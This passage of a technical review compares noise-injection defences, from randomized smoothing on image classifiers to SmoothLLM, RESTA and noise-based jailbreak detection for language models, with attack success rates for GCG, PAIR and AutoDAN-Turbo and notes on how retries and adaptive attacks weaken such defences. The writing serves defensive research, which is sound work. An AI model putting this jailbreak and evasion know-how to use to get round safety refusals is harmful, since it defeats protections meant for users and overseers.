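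Under strong attack, a single draw scores better than an average over many, but this adds little security. If the network mislabels an attacked image 60% of the time, an attacker who fails once can try the same image again.

### Attackers who keep trying

Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something after their parents have refused. The attacker resubmits exactly the same image and only needs to see the label.

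Averaging protects against retries by making each prediction more reliable. If a single draw labels an image correctly 60% of the time, the chance that the network labels it correctly on all ten attempts is only $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. Averaging 51 draws per prediction raises that chance to 46%, but the defender must then run 51 passes for each query the attacker sends.

To measure how accuracy falls over repeated attempts, Lucas and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through a network and grouped the results into separate predictions. They did not alter the images adversarially, so the loss of accuracy came from the randomness alone.

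Certificates have the same weakness. Lecuyer and colleagues note that an attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate by submitting the same image many times. If each certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts can reach 64%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is at most 2%. Certification takes so much computation because it requires high confidence, and that confidence is more valuable when attackers can retry.

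Using the same noise for every prediction stops an attacker from succeeding by resubmitting the same input, and with a few copies per prediction, smoothing withstands PGD as well as with fresh noise. But the certificate no longer holds, because it requires noise that the attacker can't know in advance. Fixed noise can reduce robustness in practice too. Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. One fixed noise pattern lowered its accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise.

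A designer could instead generate the noise from the image, so that the same image always receives the same noise. An attacker could get around this by changing one pixel by one step, which would produce new noise for practically the same image.

### Repeating only the fragile layers

On analog chips, the noise is unwanted, and averaging can reduce it one layer at a time. If the chip runs a layer $n$ times on the same input and passes on the average output, the standard deviation of that layer's noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Some layers tolerate more noise than others, so running every layer equally often wastes computation on the robust ones.

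Klein compares running every layer twice with spending the same total number of runs mainly on the fragile layers:

| Network and data | Batch normalisation | Every layer twice | More runs for fragile layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Yes | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | No | 68.2% | 87.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | No | 38.9% | 43.4% |
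| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | No | 57.2% | 62.4% |

The largest gain came from a network with eight noisy positions, where the first position received 8 of the 16 runs, another received two and the other six received one each. The comparison holds the number of runs constant, but not necessarily the energy used. The first layer of a fully connected network is often the largest, so running it eight times may use more energy than running every layer twice.

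Averaging a noise layer's output over several runs makes little sense when a designer adds the noise on purpose. Four runs halve the noise, but halving $\sigma$ does the same without the extra computation. Averaging at the end of the network can give a different result from reducing the noise, because each noisy copy has already passed through the nonlinear layers.

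## Language models: noise in the prompt, the embeddings or the hidden layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No token lies halfway between two others, so Gaussian noise can't be added to text as it can to pixels. Input noise therefore means altering characters or words. The first place for Gaussian noise is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, as in a vision transformer. Each block adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Designers can add noise to the residual stream, to the activations inside a block, or to the weights.

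Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. An attacker can usually write anything, so there is no small perturbation budget like 8/255. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Instead of clean accuracy, researchers often measure usefulness with AlpacaEval, which has another model compare the answers with reference answers, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

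### Random changes to the prompt

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to prompts:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change $q$% of the characters in each.
2. Generate an answer to every copy.
3. Have a judge, which can be a simple text check or another model, mark each answer as harmful or harmless, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

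The method works best against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised and usually meaningless string of characters to the prompt. These strings stop working after a few random changes. GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 52% against Llama 2, two open models. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters swapped, those rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. One extra copy helps this much because a tie counts as harmless, so the attack succeeds only if both answers are harmful. With more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%.

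If each copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the vote defeats it with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this probability is 95% for $\alpha = 0.7$ but only 37% for $\alpha = 0.4$, so voting makes the likelier outcome even more likely, as it does with images. To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix always works until $k$ of its characters have changed and always fails after that. Their typical Llama 2 prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of the prompt alters about nine suffix characters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) develops a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM and starts from a similar assumption.

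SmoothLLM's assumption that an attack relies on a fragile suffix doesn't hold for PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. The meaning of the rewritten request often survives a few typos. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Altering characters also makes the model less useful. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9%. Newer models have the same problem. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that random changes to prompts lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, by a relative 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and 22.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The drop for one small model was not statistically significant. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that the added robustness does not justify this loss, and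 uses transformations that preserve the meaning instead.

Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian certificate doesn't transfer directly to text, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings doesn't solve the problem, because an adversarial suffix makes the prompt longer and L2 distance isn't defined between prompts of different lengths. Text certificates therefore use discrete noise. *CluCERT* (2025) randomly masks words, replaces them with similar ones and returns the most probable class. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing guarantees to more general discrete noise.

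### Noise on the embeddings

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, add noise to the embeddings and vote while the answer is being written. Their method, RESTA, works like this:

1. Make ten noisy copies of the user's embedded prompt, leaving the system prompt alone.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the token each would write next.
3. Add the most popular token to the answer, and append it without noise to all ten copies.
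4. Repeat for the first 20 tokens, then finish the answer from the original prompt without noise.

Hase and colleagues use noise only while generating the first 20 tokens of an answer, because an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The noise doesn't protect against failures later in the answer.

The experiments covered plain Gaussian noise and several versions that depend on the embedding's direction. One of these versions only stretches or shrinks the embedding, unless a large negative draw reverses it. Plain noise took effect at $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.04, and stretching noise between 0.2 and 1.2. The gap is smaller than it looks because plain noise is added to every number in the embedding. A Vicuna-13B embedding has 5,120 numbers, so plain noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ has a typical length of $0.02\sqrt{5120}$, or about 1.4.

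To separate the effect of placement from the effect of voting, they also combined character changes with the same token-by-token vote. The results for Vicuna-13B, with stretching noise on the embeddings, were:

| Attack | Defence | Attack succeeds | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| GCG | Character changes, token votes | 44% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
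| GCG | Embedding noise, $\sigma = 0.8$ | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| PAIR | Character changes, token votes | 63.4% | 46.1% | 32.3% |
| PAIR | Embedding noise, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 50.0% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| PAIR | Embedding noise, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

On Vicuna, at the same IFEval score of 31.4%, the GCG attack succeeds 9% of the time against embedding noise and 44% of the time against character changes to the prompt. This is good evidence for moving the noise from the prompt to the embeddings, at least for that model. On Llama-2-7B, both kinds of noise cut the success rate of a random-search attack from 69% to 0% with little loss of usefulness, so that result doesn't show which is better.

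The attack prompts came from a public collection made for undefended models. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) also ran PAIR directly against the defended models. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR's success rate rose from 30% to 36% against RESTA and from 55% to 63% against SmoothLLM. However, a service that uses someone else's closed model may be able to add noise only to the prompt, since adding it to the embeddings requires access to the model's internals.

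### What averaging costs when the output is a long text

Written answers can't easily be averaged the way an image classifier's scores can. SmoothLLM instead labels each answer harmful or harmless, which requires complete answers and a reliable judge. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often made the model reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, and that several judges classified this reply as a jailbreak. RESTA needs no judge, because all the copies continue from the same token after each vote. A designer could average the token probabilities instead of counting votes.

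Suppose the answer has 300 tokens and the defence uses ten copies. Counting every token that the model has to process in every copy gives:

| Method | 50-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 350 | 1,300 |
| Ten whole answers, then a vote | 3,500 | 13,000 |
| Vote at every token | 3,500 | 13,000 |
| Vote on the first 20 tokens only | 1,050 | 11,500 |

In the last row, with the short prompt, the ten noisy copies process 70 tokens each, and the clean copy processes the usual 350. Stopping the vote after 20 tokens saves a lot of computation when the prompt is short but very little when it is long, because the model still has to process ten noisy copies of the prompt. The table doesn't include the computation used to run the judge.

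Adding noise only in later layers would let the noisy copies share the earlier layers' computation on the prompt. They could also share it on the answer if they voted on each token, but not if they voted on whole answers, because their texts would diverge as soon as two copies chose different tokens.

### Hidden layers and weights

Layer-by-layer evidence for language models is thin. No experiment here measures fluency, task accuracy and refusals together at each depth.

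Lin and colleagues compared how noise in the prompt, the embeddings and the hidden layers affects refusals. Their defence searches for noise that makes the model refuse, rather than averaging over draws, and treats the prompt as a jailbreak if it finds any. They found that noise caused refusals less often the deeper they injected it, and that hidden-layer noise had to be very strong. They suggest that early noise has more layers in which to build up. Another possible reason is that the residual stream tends to grow as each block adds to it, so noise of a fixed size is relatively weaker in deeper layers.

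Strong noise on the embeddings produced gibberish, but at lower strengths, refusals alternated with unaffected answers as the noise increased. The finished method adds noise to the embeddings. It detected 87% to 100% of PAIR prompts, but only 52% to 68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger attack that combines several strategies. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of ordinary prompts. Most of the computation goes to ordinary prompts, because the search stops early only when it finds a refusal.

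In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested noise in the hidden layers of BERT and RoBERTa, two older models, used here to classify news articles and film reviews. The attacks swap words for synonyms and use the model's output scores to decide which words to change. Noise in an early layer protected better than noise in a later one. Noise in all layers protected best, though some of that advantage may come from the larger total amount of noise.

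They also varied where within the blocks they added the noise. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, one of the synonym attacks. The summary token is a special token the model adds to each text for classification.

| Model and data | No noise | Embeddings | Attention outputs, all tokens | Attention outputs, summary token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 36.8% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 50.1% |
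| RoBERTa, news | 41.0% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 50.2% |
| BERT, reviews | 11.9% | 27.8% | 30.2% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa, reviews | 11.4% | 29.8% | 36.4% | 64.7% |

Embedding noise comes last in every row. The comparison is fairly even, since clean accuracy differs by less than 1.5 points between the noisy versions in each row. The exact position of the noise also matters a lot. Moving the noise on BERT's summary token from the output of the attention layers to their input cut its accuracy on reviews from 49.1% to 25.6%.

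For models that write text, the most detailed test concerns hallucination detection rather than robustness. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) generate ten answers with noise in the feed-forward layers and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the model is wrong. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the best noise strength was 0.05 for the upper layers and 0.01 for the middle and lower ones, and they used 0.005 for noise in every layer. They attribute the weaker setting for lower layers to errors building up on the way to the output. Noise in the upper layers barely changed the accuracy of a ten-answer vote on school maths problems, which was 24.1% with noise and 23.6% without.

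They add the same noise vector in every chosen layer, because independent noise can partly cancel out in the residual stream. If twelve layers passed their noise on unchanged, identical noise would add up to 12 times the noise of one layer, and independent noise to only about 3.5 times. They didn't test any attacks, so the results show how much noise the model tolerates but not how well the noise protects it.

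The type of layer matters as well as its depth. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) added noise to the inputs of two matrices in every block and found that the model tolerated less noise at the last feed-forward matrix than at the attention output matrix.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that as noise on all the weights increases, performance barely changes at first and then collapses. This held for general knowledge, maths and coding in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and larger models tolerated more noise. Noise inside a model can also weaken its refusals, which is consistent with *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) and with Gu, Huang and colleagues' work on small internal perturbations, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*. Chen and colleagues argue that a model that tolerates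 more weight noise should also withstand changes to its input better. That is a reason to train for such tolerance, but it doesn't show that running a model with noisy weights stops jailbreaks.

### Which findings from image classifiers hold for text

Several findings about query-based attacks also hold for text classifiers. Hoang and colleagues let TextBugger, another synonym attack, average over repeated queries. Averaging within the same query budget weakened the attack, raising the defended BERT's accuracy on news from 50.1% to 72.2%. With ten times the budget, accuracy fell to 40.5%, not far above the undefended model's 35.2%. The defence remained much more effective on film reviews, where accuracy was 38.6%, compared with 9.2% for the undefended model.

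Noise and adversarial training also work well together on text. Adding hidden-layer noise to an adversarially trained BERT raised its accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 49.9% to 63.2% on news and from 28.9% to 50.3% on film reviews. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a point.

An attacker who has the weights can again do better by ignoring the noise. HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose words, lowered the noisy BERT's accuracy on news to 60.8% when it attacked that model directly, and to 48.3% when it built its examples on the noise-free model.

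Researchers have not run the harder tests on noise defences for models that write text. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues attacked their defences with gradients averaged over noise draws, or with the loss smoothing that removed much of PNI's measured robustness. Robey and colleagues ran GCG on a differentiable substitute for SmoothLLM, but this was no stronger than the ordinary attack, so it may have been a poor adaptive attack. All three defences add noise to models that were not trained with it, and it is still unknown whether training with the noise, or learning a separate noise strength for each layer, would help against jailbreaks.
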